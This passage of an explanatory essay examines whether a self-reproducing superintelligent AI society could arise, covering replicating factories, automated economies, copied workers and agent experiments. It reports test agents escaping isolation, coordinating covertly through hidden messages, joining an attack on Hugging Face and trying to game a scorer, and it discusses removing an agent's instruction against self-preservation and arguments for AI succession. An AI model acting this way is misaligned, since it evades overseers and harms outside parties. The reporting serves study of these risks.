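| 99% | 10,230 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,023 tonnes | 512 tonnes |

If outside suppliers can deliver only 1,000 tonnes of parts a year, a plant with 90% closure can add only 10,000 tonnes a year, however large it gets. Its growth then changes from exponential to linear.

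The imported tenth would consist mostly of parts that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", because people likewise need small amounts of substances that their bodies can't make. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's explanation that chips head the list because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A factory that could make 99.9% of its own mass but no chips still couldn't build a working copy of itself without importing them.

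Adding a machine to make a missing part may not close the gap, because the new machine has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires, on average, m new kinds of part to make it, a factory that starts with N kinds of part ends up with

N + mN + m²N + … = N/(1 − m).

With 1,000 kinds of part, the total is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower m by using the same few standard parts in as many machines as possible.

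### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979, a group of NASA advisers considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the equipment made only solar cells, but less than 20 years if it also made more equipment.

NASA followed this up with a ten-week study in the summer of 1980. The organisers had informally decided to avoid full self-replication, which was controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, came in the third week and insisted that someone look at it. Four participants, including Freitas, formed a new team. NASA published their proposal in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982). One of their two main designs works like this:

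1. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon. Robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs.
2. Mining robots dig up soil around the factory, and a chemical plant separates it into useful elements.
3. Machines cast the materials into parts and finish the precise ones with lasers.
4. Assembly robots turn the parts into products or more factory, under a growing roof of solar cells.

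The seed would spend a year setting itself up and then produce its own mass every working year. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, calculates that if each unit builds one copy a year, there will be 512 units after ten working years. If all the units cooperate on each new one, so that it starts work sooner, there will be about 12,000, producing over a million tons a year. (The study's table counts ten working years as twenty calendar years, presumably because the Moon is dark half the time.)

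The team also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the number of tons of soil per ton of machinery is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant can extract. The study puts E at 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. A machine that was 20% aluminium would need about 3 tons of soil per ton of machine to supply the aluminium. If it was also 1% copper, it would need about 750. The design sensibly uses aluminium wire with basalt insulation.

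The same plant can extract many elements from one load of soil, so the scarcest element determines the total. For three possible mixtures of elements, the study found:

| What the factory is made of | Number of elements | Tons of soil per ton of factory, for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| The materials that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 |
| An average of the nonfuel resources people use | 28 | 1,631 |
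| The team's lunar design | 18 | 45 |

All three mixtures reach 90% closure with just 2 to 14 tons of soil. The last few percent require far more soil, and the study concludes that it may be cheaper to import them from Earth.

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) puts the seed's total mass between 63 and 146 tons. Estimates for the section that makes the parts range from 137 kilograms to about 20 tons. The team describes the design as a proof of principle and its numbers as "only crude estimates". They proposed starting with a robot that assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. The copy would then have to do the same. NASA never funded the programme.

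The study also says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". On Earth, this may be the most important question about premise 4. The world economy has complete closure, so a machine society that controlled all of it could reproduce its hardware, but nobody knows how small a part would be enough.

### Molecular machines

Freitas and Merkle think that the problem with chips applies only to large machinery. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product. For a molecular arm that the engineer K. Eric Drexler designed, the ratio is about 50. The arm would have about 4 million atoms and, at its design speed of a million atoms a second, would handle its own mass in about 4 seconds.

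These numbers describe a design, since nobody has built such an arm. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but not that similar machines could make chips or other products to order.

Drexler popularised these ideas in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he warned about "gray goo", runaway machines that would turn living things into copies of themselves. He later said he wished he had never used the term, and argued that a molecular factory would not need parts that could reproduce on their own. AI systems are nowhere near building either kind of machine, so arguments about the next few decades mostly concern ordinary factories and robots.

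### Robots and automated laboratories

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI can now supply some of the control. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

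Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots companies made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

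The growth in humanoids is a poor guide to the future because most of them can't do much useful work yet, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Of the robots in this table, robot arms do most of the serious factory work, and their production has grown slowly.

Binder argues that intelligence is the main thing robots lack. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. This is good evidence that, with a competent operator, robot bodies are adequate for many skilled physical jobs. However, Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that the machines were a poor substitute for hands.

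In an automated laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots prepare the sample, instruments measure it, and the program uses the result to choose the next experiment. An AI system could use such a laboratory to learn things it can't learn by training on its own output, such as how strong a new alloy is. It would not need a person at each step, but it would still have to wait for the sample to heat, cool or break.

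### The case for an industrial explosion

Once robots can do all the work that production requires, they can build more robots, along with the factories and power stations to support them. Output could then grow much faster than it does now. People call this an "industrial explosion".

Binder's version starts from an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, which he says current systems are not close to doing. He then assumes no further inventions and no self-improvement to superintelligence, and asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow. His data are the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and records of the equipment each industry owns.

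The calculation uses another of von Neumann's ideas. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. Let A be what the industries use up per unit of output, including repairs, and K the machines and buildings they need per unit of yearly output. If all of them grow at the same rate g and people consume nothing, then

x = A·x + g·K·x.

The industries use A·x to keep running and g·K·x to expand. Solving for g gives the economy's maximum growth rate, which for a single industry is g = (1 − A)/K. If that industry uses up 40% of its output and needs 0.9 units of equipment for each unit it makes in a year (invented figures), g is about 0.67 a year, and output doubles in just over 12 months.

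Binder gets these results from the real tables:

| Situation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested, the rest for people | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

He explains that the present economy grows slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless without extra workers, but robots remove that limit. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing work that pays $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

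He also answers several objections. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, but solar, nuclear and batteries could replace it. In an interview with Forethought, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

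### Chips, power and construction time

The tables give a good idea of how much an automated economy would need in total, but they are less useful for finding a single part that would hold everything up, because a US industry category averages over many products and leading chip plants depend on suppliers abroad. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth. That doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because higher spending doesn't reliably produce more advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and those machines are vitamin parts for the whole AI industry.

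Robots have a similar bottleneck, though an easier one. Their joints need precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak motion into slow, strong motion. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else used any. They think very strong demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Chip production would probably expand more slowly, because advanced chips need clean rooms and nanometre accuracy, while reducers need only micrometre accuracy and no clean room.

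Electricity generation would also take time to expand. Binder estimates that if sufficiently capable AI arrived today, generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software doubles twenty times in 50 months, by which time electricity generation would barely have doubled once.

New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. In the one-industry example, the doubling time rises from about 12 months to 19 if every new plant takes a year to build, and to about 25 months if it takes two years. Such delays would slow an industrial explosion considerably but not prevent it.

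Denain and Rivière also looked at wartime production. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the US still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they think companies could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Binder expects tens of millions "within a few years". The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

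### Tests in the real world

Peter Bentley objects that self-improvement also requires better hardware and exhaustive real-world tests. His objection is most convincing for systems that build their own machines. He told Live Science that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning have let programs improve from feedback for decades, but that those programs still depended on human expertise and physical computers.

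Some physical tests are slow no matter how intelligent the tester is. If a robot's gearbox has to last 20,000 hours, running one for that long takes 2.3 years. Engineers can shorten the test by increasing the load, but they have to know that a heavy load wears out the gears in the same way as years of normal use. Testing a thousand gearboxes at once for a month would reveal early failures but miss a fault that appears in the second year.

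Simulation can replace many tests when people understand the physics well. Chip designers already simulate circuits before manufacturing them, and a more capable AI could probably catch more mistakes that way. Simulation would help less with a new material or manufacturing process, where the simulator needs measurements that nobody has made. An AI could also need fewer experiments by choosing them better. Bentley's demand for exhaustive testing is therefore too strict, especially since human engineers rarely test anything exhaustively.

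Even so, an AI system that tried to do without people would have to keep chip plants, power stations and the factories that supply them running. It would also have to find the faults in its own designs before they spread to the machines it needed for repairs.

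## What a superintelligent society would be

Machines that could copy themselves and run their own factories would not necessarily form a society. Premise 5 requires a lasting, self-reproducing population of AI systems that is superintelligent as a whole. People who write about superintelligence often have another arrangement in mind. The main candidates are:

- one dominant system that makes every important decision, such as the single machine that Good wanted the United Nations to control
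- many copies of one system, with the same weights but different tasks and memories
- a mixed population of AI systems with different weights, owners and goals
- a joint society of people and machines, whose achievements depend on both

A population of copies or a mixed population could satisfy premise 5, but a joint society satisfies it only if the AI systems would still be superintelligent without the people.

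It is harder to say when a population of copies is one system. I. J. Good thought that for machines in close communication this would be a matter of definition. A useful test is whether every part would make the same decision given the same information. If so, the population works like one decision-maker spread over many computers. Members of a society can weigh the same evidence differently or pursue different goals. Copies of a language model are a borderline case, because they start out identical but each works from its own instructions and records.

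A society can also have a single ruler. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI system or a world government. Such a world could contain billions of different agents.

### Superintelligence without a superintelligent member

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
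- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.

The members of a collective superintelligence can be ordinary. An aircraft company can build an airliner even though no employee understands more than a small part of it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the older example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

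A definition from Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *The Age of Superintelligence*, makes the point formally. Let Γ be a cognitive test, Γ_M the score of a model M, and Γ_H the human score. Superintelligence exists when

∀Γ ∃M : Γ_M ≥ Γ_H,

which means that for every test there is some model that does at least as well as people. The order of the two symbols matters. Reversing them would require one model that does well on every test, whereas this version allows a different model for each. (Ishizaki and Sugiyama also count a model that could build the required one in a finite time.)

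The formula is too weak because it requires only that models match people, and it applies to each test separately. A thousand specialist models could satisfy it and still fail to run a hospital if nothing assigned each part of the job to the right model and combined the results.

Bostrom expects a collective to do best on problems it can split into parts whose solutions it can check separately. Its advantage is smaller when the solution depends on one deep insight. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. But Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If premises 1 and 2 hold, a society of unremarkable AI researchers might therefore produce a quality superintelligence.

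### A country, a planet and a city

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combines all three forms in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. He expects that the computers used to train a model this capable could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a copy would do more than eight years of thinking in a month, though Amodei notes that slow equipment or software could limit it.

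The copies could work on separate tasks or together. The image assumes that millions of copies can be coordinated, and it doesn't specify their motives, which could range from complete obedience to something alien. "Country" is partly a metaphor, because someone else owns the datacenter and decides how many geniuses it runs. If the owner starts every copy, the population does not reproduce by itself.

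In his 2019 book *Novacene*, the chemist James Lovelock described a society that needs no owner. Its members are electronic beings that evolve from present-day AI, design and build themselves, and think up to 10,000 times as fast as people. This would require premise 4 to hold in full.

Lovelock expected these beings to keep other life around because they too would need a cool planet, and living things help regulate its temperature. That is a reason to keep forests and plankton, but a weaker reason to keep people, who contribute little to cooling the planet and currently warm it. The argument also depends on the beings staying on Earth and not finding an easier way to cool it, such as a sunshade in space.

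Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to resemble a growing city, in which eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could split into several copies, give each a subtask and later recombine the results. They think the idea of superintelligence as a single enormous mind is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps came from larger social units, not better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member lived.

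Part of their evidence comes from single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like a conversation, with one voice proposing an idea and another questioning it. When the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, conversational behaviour increased. Models first trained on conversational reasoning also improved faster than those trained on monologues.

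These experiments are good evidence that arguing both sides helps a model reason, but weaker evidence about societies, because the same weights generate every voice. If an internal debate counts as a society, then a single enormous mind that argues with itself is also a society, and the contrast between the two disappears.

The historical argument has a similar limit. It shows that social organisation has made people more capable, but no one could enlarge or copy their brains. Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of the future. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that people could control accounts and pose as agents, so it is hard to tell which behaviour came from AI.

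Their joint society would also have to cope with members who think at very different speeds. Agents thinking at 100 times human speed would have years of thinking time between the monthly meetings of a human committee. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying that present democracies, economies and legal systems are not built for AI's rate of progress.

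### What copying does to wages

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* works out the economics of a population of copied minds in the most detail. An "em", short for "emulation", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan fine enough to model its cells, that behaves as the person would. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. In his scenario, copies of the same person form clans whose members trust one another, and many copies exist only for the few hours a task takes.

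Hanson assumes that brain emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI. That now looks unlikely, since nobody has emulated a human brain and language models already do a lot of skilled work. But his central argument depends only on workers being cheap to copy.

Suppose a copy costs c dollars an hour to run and earns w. If making a copy costs almost nothing and anyone may do it, then whenever w is above c, somebody can add another copy and gain w − c an hour. The best-paid jobs fill up first, so each extra copy does slightly less valuable work, and competition brings the wage of all the copies down to that level. Copying continues until

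w = c.

For an example with invented numbers, let c be $3, which is about what a high-end chip costs to rent for an hour on Hintze's figures. Let N be the number of copies, and let the hourly wage be 60 × √(1,000/N):

| Copies | Wage per hour | All wages per hour | Total output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 10,000 | $19 | $190,000 | $380,000 |
| 100,000 | $6 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
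| 400,000 | $3 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |

Copying stops when there are 400,000 copies. Each copy then earns a twentieth of what the first ones earned, although output is 20 times as high. Half of output goes to wages, and the other half goes to the owners of whatever the copies work with, such as land and factories. A person who does the same job no better than a copy can also charge only $3 an hour, which would not cover food and rent in most rich countries.

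Several things could stop the fall in wages, or at least change who gains from it.

If one company owned the only good model, it would charge the most profitable price, $6 in this example, and run 100,000 copies at a profit of $300,000 an hour. It would stop copying early because it gains from scarcity. A rival with an equally good model, or an open-weight release, would push the price back towards $3. Ishizaki and Sugiyama expect society to split into those who possess superintelligence and those who do not, which assumes that the owners can keep everyone else from getting it. Their disagreement with Hanson, who assumes that copies compete, is largely about who controls copying.

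Chips might also run short. If there were enough for only 10,000 copies, the wage would stay at $19, but chip owners could raise their rent until the cost of running a copy matched the wage.

A government could limit the number of copies or set a minimum wage. Copies that legally owned themselves could agree not to work for less than $10. Either arrangement has to cover nearly everyone, because a single clan willing to work for $3 could copy itself until it had most of the jobs.

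Some things that make a worker valuable, such as a customer's trust in that particular worker, might not copy well. Rapid economic growth could also create enough new jobs to keep wages up for a while. But starting a copy takes minutes once a chip is free, while even Binder's fully automated economy needs about a year to double. Growth alone therefore probably could not keep wages far above the cost of running a copy.

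Companies currently own the copies of their models, and customers pay the companies. So w is a rental price, and the copies receive nothing.

### What populations of agents have done

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from Altera, describes societies of language-model agents in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and build things. Altera ran simulations with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the server, and the largest simulation it analysed was a single run with 500 agents.

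In one experiment, researchers gave 30 agents identical personalities and the same goal, to build an efficient village. Within 20 minutes, the agents had taken on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and they mostly kept to them. When the researchers removed the software module that tracks other agents' intentions, the roles became much more alike and didn't last. Identical agents can therefore divide labour if each takes account of what the others are doing.

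In another experiment, researchers gave 25 agents a law requiring them to deposit 20% of their possessions in a shared chest, and the agents roughly complied. Three other agents campaigned against the tax. After a vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, average payments fell to 9%. When the researchers blocked any change in the law, payments stayed the same. The agents followed and amended rules, but people had written the first law and designed the voting system.

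To study how ideas spread, the researchers placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, among the 500 agents. They counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti", even if it was only talking about food. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but it could never have fallen, because an agent remained a convert whatever it said later. The experiment shows that words spread through the population, but not that the agents came to share a religion.

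*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran a much smaller population on the internet rather than in the game. Its six agents ran for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had long-term memories, websites and social media accounts, but no assigned task beyond keeping themselves going. One agent, sami, became the one the others addressed most often, while another, liv, started exchanges most often.

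The agents also built a way to recognise one another. An outsider can't easily tell an independent agent from a person who pastes in a model's output, which was the problem on Moltbook. Sami proposed that established agents sign a digital fingerprint of a newcomer's memory to vouch that it had existed continuously. The other agents adopted this, along with a procedure for moving an agent's encrypted memory elsewhere if the group agreed that its host computer had failed.

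Masumori and colleagues acknowledge shaping these results. They deleted a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation and replaced it with a statement that the agent was artificial life. Self-started activity then rose steeply. They also added new software during the run, so the experiment shows what such agents can do when encouraged but gives little evidence of what they would do by default.

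The largest spontaneous example came from tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 of the agents found one another through a shared software store and used it as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

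One agent started the board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. A second agent with a larger budget became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, but the signals sometimes failed and conflicts followed. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to give up their own tasks for experiments that would inform the group.

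Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), David Rein of METR called the group a "complex mini-society", which is a fair description of its organisation. The group was more capable than its members, but that alone is far from superintelligence.

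### Whether copies add judgement

People get better decisions from groups partly because different people make different mistakes. Suppose each member of a group answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and the majority decides. The result depends heavily on how often the members share their errors:

| Members | Fully independent answers | Everyone gives the same answer on half the questions | Everyone always gives the same answer |
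|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 60% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 80% | 60% |

A similar limit applies to averages of numerical estimates. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, n members are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,200 members and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten, and adding a million more would not raise it above ten.

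Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because their instructions differ and each answer involves some randomness. But they have the same weights, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is probably well above zero. Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. Using a mix of models would help, but perhaps less than the number of companies suggests.

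In the July incident, the agents found a general way to produce passing answers within about four hours. Most then acted on the mistaken assumption that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and the group spent much of its effort over the following days trying to get around this nonexistent check. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributes nearly all of the activity to one internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared weights may explain why so few agents questioned the assumption. But the agents had also read the same paper about the test and one another's messages, which might have led a group of people to make the same mistake. Giving the same task to agents running on different models would help to separate these causes.

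Communication can make such errors worse. In an example from *Project Sid*, an agent replies "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe while another part of its software sends it off to explore. The agent that asked may then try to mine with a pickaxe it never received, and pass the error on. In OpenLife, the agents' independent work became more distinctive over time, but their conversations converged on the same style. This suggests that discussion can reduce the variety in a group, though it doesn't prove that the agents share errors.

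Copies are more clearly useful when they have different information. In July, agents in separate test environments could try different experiments and report the results, so each could add something new without unusual judgement. Copies also help when a verifier is available, because one correct attempt is enough even if the other 999 share an error. A society of copies would probably be strong in mathematics and programming, but much less reliable on questions where it has to trust the majority.

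This matters for the institutions that Evans and colleagues propose, in which some AI systems check others. For example, a labour department's AI would audit a company's hiring algorithm. If both ran on the same model, the auditor might miss the faults it was meant to find. Investigators of the July incident faced a similar problem. According to Mother Jones, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

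### Whether the institutions last

A court can outlast all its judges because the role has written rules and somebody appoints and pays the next judge. Evans and colleagues want agent institutions to work the same way, with roles that matter more than whoever fills them. Language-model agents suit this in one respect, since a new run already depends on written records for anything it knows about earlier runs. *Autoreflection* quotes an essay, possibly by an AI agent, that calls such minds "rain, not river", meaning that the pattern continues but each instance starts without the experiences of the last.

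Written memory can help an agent continue from one session to the next, but reading it costs money. In its early weeks, sami had to wake every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget reading its diary and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its description of itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up".

None of the three populations supported itself or produced its own new members:

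| Population | How long it ran | Where new members came from | What kept it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid*, 500 agents | At least two hours | The researchers created them all | Altera's servers |
| OpenLife, six agents | About twelve weeks, and continuing | The researchers added them | A starting balance of $600, then $15 a day |
| The July message board, about 1,200 agents | About five days | OpenAI started more test runs | OpenAI's computers |

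OpenLife came closest to testing whether agents could support themselves. Masumori and colleagues had intended each agent to live on what it earned, but all of them would have run out of money, so the researchers introduced the daily allowance. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. This was the first income any agent had earned independently, and it equalled a third of one day's allowance. Some obstacles, such as websites that require a phone number, could not be overcome with more skill, but the researchers also found the agents much worse at choosing profitable work than at doing assigned tasks.

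The group using the July message board depended on a few members and had no evident way to replace them. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity directed at Hugging Face had dropped sharply. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, which may partly explain the drop.

The habit of leaving messages outlasted any one group of agents. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that agents had been leaving notes for one another through the same software store during training runs since May. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July agents had found a new method, putting messages in directory names. Later agents may have rediscovered the same opportunity. Alternatively, training may have rewarded runs in which the notes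 helped. The habit could then have passed into the weights and reappeared in new copies without any written record.

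## Whether such a society would be desirable

Most people who welcome a superintelligent society expect it to make human lives longer, richer and safer. A smaller group thinks a future run by better minds would be good in itself, even if no people remained to enjoy it. These views can conflict, because such a society could be very good for its own members and still kill everyone else.

### What people could gain

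About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If millions of AI researchers found treatments decades earlier than people would have, they could save an enormous number of lives. The economic gains could also be very large. On Binder's figures, a fully automated economy that left half its output for people would double every 20 months. After ten years, people would consume roughly 40 times as much as they do now. (Output would grow 64-fold, but people now consume about four-fifths of it, so half is a smaller share.)

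In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, five of the speakers argue that superintelligent AI is more likely to prevent humanity's destruction than to cause it, because humanity already faces threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. This conclusion doesn't follow from the existing threats alone, since a new technology can remove old dangers and add a larger one.

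Few of these benefits require premise 5. A company could set a million copies of a model to work on cancer under human direction and switch them off afterwards. Anyone who prefers a lasting society that reproduces by itself has to name a benefit that AI systems under human control couldn't provide. The most plausible one is speed, because having people check every step slows the work.

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. If a year of extra safety work lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion), the delay would, on average, prevent as many deaths as it caused.

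*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. A year of useful safety work could plausibly reduce a risk that large by 0.4 percentage points. But about two thirds of those surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nobody knows how much a year of work would reduce the risk.

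The calculation changes if it includes people who don't yet exist. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises Bostrom's estimate that a future in space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. With that many lives at stake, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any delay. The essay rejects this argument. One good reason to doubt it is that it assumes space would stay empty if AI killed everyone. If AI systems settled space instead, the size of the loss would depend on whether their lives count.

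### Handing the future to better minds

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to future digital life. The view that AI may or should replace humanity is now called successionism. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that this view is gaining momentum, and that some successionists, such as Daniel Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species replacing people.

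Some supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for fast and unconstrained technological development, hold a similar view. Beff writes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, and thinks consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars.

The most prominent academic defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, gives his argument in four steps:

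1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepts all four, but the first and last are weaker than they look. Humanity can ban something without a unified point of view, as it did when countries that disagreed about most other things agreed to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most intelligent people also rarely govern the rest, although an intelligence gap as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees probably would decide who holds power.

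Succession could be inevitable without being good, and Sutton allows for bad outcomes. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says parents can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, whereas people will understand the minds they design and can therefore change them. That understanding is more a hope than a present fact, because developers train today's models and understand only part of how the resulting weights work. Sutton also suggests that designed minds may design one another instead of replicating, so his successor society might not need premise 3.

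Sutton adds that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replies that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answers that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present is "pretty bad". Patel counters that change can also be harmful, citing the Bolshevik Revolution.

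Near the end, Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary. This is a significant concession, because a voluntary succession would need the consent of the people it replaced, and the fourth step describes power passing to the most intelligent beings whether or not anyone agrees.

The two standards of a good future give different verdicts in only some cases:

| Outcome | Good for people? | Good if any mind's experience counts? |
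|---|---|---|
| People flourish, and AI systems feel nothing | Yes | Yes |
| People and AI systems both flourish | Yes | Yes, perhaps far more so |
| People die out, and AI systems have good lives | No | Possibly |
| People die out, and AI systems feel nothing | No | No |

Someone who cares about experience rather than species should therefore want to know whether the successors would have experiences, but nobody can yet tell. *The memetics of AI successionism*, which discusses how such ideas spread, lists "You can't take AI replacement back" as a possible counter-slogan. This is a better argument than most slogans, because people who wait until they understand machine experience can still choose succession later, whereas nobody could correct the mistake if machines that feel nothing had already replaced them.

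Jasmine Sun, who studies Silicon Valley culture, argues in an interview summarised by Qureshi that because so few people can build leading AI systems, their personal beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of civilisation. She finds it troubling that some prominent figures don't agree that humans should stay in control.

### Goals that change with each generation

Even if the first systems have good goals, their successors may not. This worry assumes that each generation of AI trains the next and that training never passes on goals perfectly. If each generation passes on 99% of the goals it received, the share of the original goals that survives n generations is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% after 100 generations.

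The calculation assumes that each goal has an independent 1% chance of being lost and that nobody restores lost goals. These are strong assumptions. If the same fragile 1% of goals fails every time, the other 99% survive indefinitely. If training always pushes in one direction, such as towards pleasing whoever grades the answers, small errors add up instead of cancelling out, and the result could be worse than calculated.

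Correction makes an even bigger difference:

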